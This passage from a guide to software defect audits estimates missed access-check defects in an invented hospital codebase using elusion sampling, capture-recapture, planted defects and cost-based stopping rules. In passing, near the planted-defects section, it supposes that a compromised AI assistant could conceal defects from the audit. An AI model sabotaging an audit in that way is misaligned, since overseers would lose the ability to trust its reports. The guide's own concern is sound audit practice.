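A random sample does not depend on what the search methods can detect. Of the 40,000 functions, 39,100 are unflagged. Suppose the auditor picks 1,000 of these at random and someone reads them all, which takes about 83 hours at five minutes each. If two turn out to be defective:

missed defects = 2/1,000 × 39,100 ≈ 78

recall = 160 / (160 + 78) = 67%

Two defects are too few for a precise estimate. The exact 95% interval for the defect rate is 0.024% to 0.72%, which means between 9 and 282 missed defects, so recall could be from about 36% to 94%.

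Even if the sample contained no defects, many could remain undetected. By the same formula as for random tests, a sample of 1,000 has about a 5% chance of containing no defects when 3 in every 1,000 functions are defective. More generally, after finding nothing in n random items, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n (the rule of three). Here that still allows 0.3% of 39,100, or 117 missed defects, and a recall as low as 160/277 = 58%.

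Grossman and Cormack give a slightly higher limit for the same situation because they use the upper end of a two-sided interval, which is about 3.7/n. For 1,600 documents with no relevant ones, they calculate 0.23%, whereas the rule of three gives 0.19%.

This method avoids the shared blind spot, but measuring that blind spot takes a large sample. If the two methods had missed 40 defects, a sample of 1,000 unflagged functions would contain one on average. If they had missed 140, it would contain between three and four. Finding two is quite likely in either case. To show by the rule of three that recall is at least 90%, the auditor would have to read about 6,600 unflagged functions and find no defects. Reading that many takes 550 hours.

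The two defects can also seed a new search. The auditor should work out why both methods missed them and look for others like them. If both defective functions get their answer from a cache that treats an expired entry as "allow", searching for other uses of that cache may find dozens more defects in an afternoon.

### When the reader misses some defects

The calculation above assumes that the reader notices every defect in the sample. If the reader catches only 80%, the two they found represent 2/0.8 = 2.5 defects in the sample. The estimate then rises to 98 missed defects, and recall falls to 62%. If the same reader had found none, the upper limit of 117 missed defects would become 147, and recall could be as low as 52%.

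The auditor can measure the reader's catch rate on known defects, as for any other reviewer, in this case by mixing those defects into the sample in their original form. The reader's catch rate on defects the search missed may be lower, because those are probably harder to recognise than the ones it found.

Having two people read the same sample is another option. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) compares ways to estimate a defect rate from two inspectors who both make mistakes, and points out that knowing which defects both found should make the estimate more precise. With only two defects in the sample, though, there is almost no overlap to measure, so known defects give more information.

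### Sampling by risk group

Reading random functions is wasteful if most of them could hardly contain the defect. The auditor can divide the unflagged code into groups and read a larger share of the riskier ones. Provenance is one way to define the groups, and what the code does is another. With new invented results:

| Unflagged functions | Number | Read | Defective | Estimated missed defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
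| Consult the policy service, directly or through a helper | 2,000 | 500 | 10 | 10/500 × 2,000 = 40 |
| Call some other outside service | 7,100 | 300 | 1 | 1/300 × 7,100 = 24 |
| All others | 30,000 | 200 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 64. Combining the groups first would give 11 defects in 1,000 functions, which would imply 430 missed defects. That is far too high because the risky functions make up half of the sample but only 5% of the unflagged code.

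The estimate is weakest for the third group. Finding no defects in 200 functions is still consistent with a defect rate of 1.5%, which would mean 450 defects among the group's 30,000 functions. Reading so few makes sense only if there is a separate reason to think the group is safe, such as a data-flow analysis showing that its functions never affect an access decision. Without such a reason, the auditor knows very little about these 30,000 functions, even though the estimate for the other 2,000 is precise.

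### Elusion tests in legal document review

Lawyers call a sample of the unflagged material an elusion test. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size* defines it as a random sample of the documents that nobody plans to review or hand over to the other side. (ACEDS is a professional association for people who manage electronic evidence.) The share of relevant documents in the sample is the elusion rate.

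A poor search can still have a low elusion rate. In Grossman and Cormack's example, 1% of the documents in a collection are relevant, so a review that finds none of them has an elusion rate of just 1%. The elusion rate in the invented audit is 0.2%, but if there are 238 defects in all, a search that flagged nothing would have a rate of only 0.6%. The auditor should therefore convert the rate into a number of missed defects and compare that with the number found.

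An elusion test also doesn't detect mistakes by the people who checked the flags. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that the test can overestimate recall for this reason, and recommends sampling the reviewed documents as well. The hospital group's reviewers dismissed 740 of the 900 flagged functions. If a second review of 200 of these finds four real defects, the reviewers probably dismissed about 15 defects in all. Adding these to the 78 estimated from the elusion test lowers the estimated recall from 67% to 63%.

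Grossman and Cormack propose one sample that covers every stage: 400 documents that the reviewers accepted, 400 that they rejected and 1,600 that the software excluded. An independent reader judges all 2,400 in random order, without knowing which group each came from. Hiding the origin matters for code too, because a reader who knows that no tool has flagged a function will expect it to be fine.

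Some consider recall and precision of about 70% consistent with an adequate legal review, partly because qualified reviewers often disagree about whether a document is relevant. But a test can show whether an access check grants access during an outage, so the legal benchmark doesn't justify missing 30% of the defects.

### Planted defects

The auditor can also measure recall directly by planting known defects and counting how many the audit finds. The method comes from error seeding, which Harlan Mills proposed at IBM in the early 1970s. The planted defects serve the same purpose as marked animals in capture-recapture.

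Suppose a colleague plants 50 defects in a copy of the codebase before the audit begins. The audit finds 35 of them, a recall of 70%, along with the 160 real ones. If it finds real defects at the same rate:

total real defects = 160 × 50 / 35 ≈ 229

About 69 real defects would then remain. The exact 95% interval for the recall runs from 55% to 82%, so the number of missed defects could be from 35 to 129. Planting 50 defects therefore gives a narrower range than reading 1,000 random functions, and takes much less work.

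The range is meaningful only if the planted defects are as hard to find as the real ones. If the colleague had planted 50 copies of variant A with different names, the audit might have found 48. The estimate would then be seven missed defects, even if the audit had overlooked every defect like variant D. Planted defects should vary in form, sometimes span multiple files, and appear in code that resembles the rest of the project. An assistant asked to write them may produce only the forms it would also recognise.

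The best defects to plant are real ones, as in the NASA experiments. The team can undo old fixes in the copy, preferably fixes for defects discovered through an outage or a user's complaint. Planting defects that the current search methods found would make those methods look more effective than they are.

Whoever plants the defects should not take part in the search and should keep the list where neither the auditor nor any assistant can read it. Before the audit, they should test that each planted defect grants access when the policy service fails. Keeping the planted defects in a separate copy of the codebase prevents the audit from adding 50 defects to the live system. Even with these precautions, a good result is little evidence about a compromised assistant.

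### When to stop

The three methods give different answers for the same audit:

| Method | Estimated missed defects | 95% interval | What could make the estimate too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-recapture | 40 | 17 to 61 | Both methods have the same blind spot |
| Planted defects | 69 | 35 to 129 | The plants are easier to find than real defects |
| Random sample of unflagged code | 78 | 9 to 282 | The reader misses defects in the sample |

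The narrowest interval comes from the method with the most doubtful assumption. The ranges overlap, so the results don't conflict, but an auditor who used only the first method would be more optimistic and more confident than the evidence supports.

A fixed target for recall is the simplest stopping rule. El-Emam and Laitenberger considered targets of 57%, the average share of defects that inspections find, and 70%. They point out that an inaccurate estimate can still lead to the right decision. If inspectors have found 20 of 30 defects and the formula gives a total of 24, their estimated recall is 83% instead of 67%, but both figures are above 57%. The hospital group could stop too early if 100 defects were invisible to both methods, because its estimated recall of 80% would meet either target while its true recall of 53% would miss both.

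A fixed target also doesn't account for the harm a missed defect could do, so it is better to compare that harm with the cost of finding another defect. If an hour of reading costs $100, the 900 flagged functions cost $7,500 to check, or about $47 per confirmed defect. Reading an unflagged function costs $8.33, and only 0.2% are defective, so finding another defect there costs about $8.33 / 0.002 = $4,200. Given the interval for the defect rate, this cost could be between roughly $1,200 and $34,000.

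If a missed defect would cause less than $1,200 of harm on average, the group can reasonably stop. If it would cause more than $34,000, the group should keep reading. An access check that exposes thousands of patient records may well exceed that limit. Between the two limits, reading another 1,000 random functions would cost about $8,300 and narrow the range. A new search based on the defects in the sample is likely to be cheaper, so the auditor should try that before reading everything.

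The stopping point can differ between parts of the code. The group might read every remaining function that can change a prescription, but only the sampled functions that format invoices. It should choose the stopping rule before seeing the results, because a team with a deadline can easily decide that any estimate is low enough.

The hospital group could also reduce the harm without finding every instance, by putting a small program between its code and the policy service. The program would return "deny" whenever the service didn't respond, so variants A, B, C and D would all refuse access during an outage, even in functions that nobody has found. This may do more good than another 500 hours of reading, but the group would still need to fix the known defects, because the program could fail and wouldn't protect code that never checks permissions.

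### The audit record

The team should keep a record detailed enough for someone else to repeat the audit:

| Part of the record | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Scope | The exact version of the code, and any repositories or types of file that the audit excluded |
| Defect | The root cause, the known variants and the list of forms that the auditor searched for |
| Searches | Every query and request, the versions of the tools and models, and the number of results |
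| Candidates | The verdict on each one, the evidence and who decided, including for dismissed candidates |
| Estimates | The counts for each method and their overlap, how the auditor drew the sample, the reader's catch rate and the intervals |
| Planted defects | The location of each one, whether the audit found it, and confirmation that none reached the live system |
| Decision | The stopping rule, the estimated remainder, the person who accepted it and what would reopen the audit |

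An audit should never conclude that no instances remain. Grossman and Cormack make the same point about legal reviews, where reviewers can estimate a recall of 70% but cannot establish it. For the hospital group, an honest conclusion would be: "We confirmed and fixed 160 defects. Two of 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged functions were defective, so we estimate that we missed about 78 defects, with a 95% interval from 9 to 282."

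If someone later finds a variant that no recorded search could have matched, the team should reopen the audit, because there are probably others like it. If a recorded search should have matched the variant, the miss has a different cause, such as a search that failed to run on part of the code or a reviewer who dismissed a real defect. The team can tell these cases apart only if it has kept the original queries and the list of dismissed candidates.
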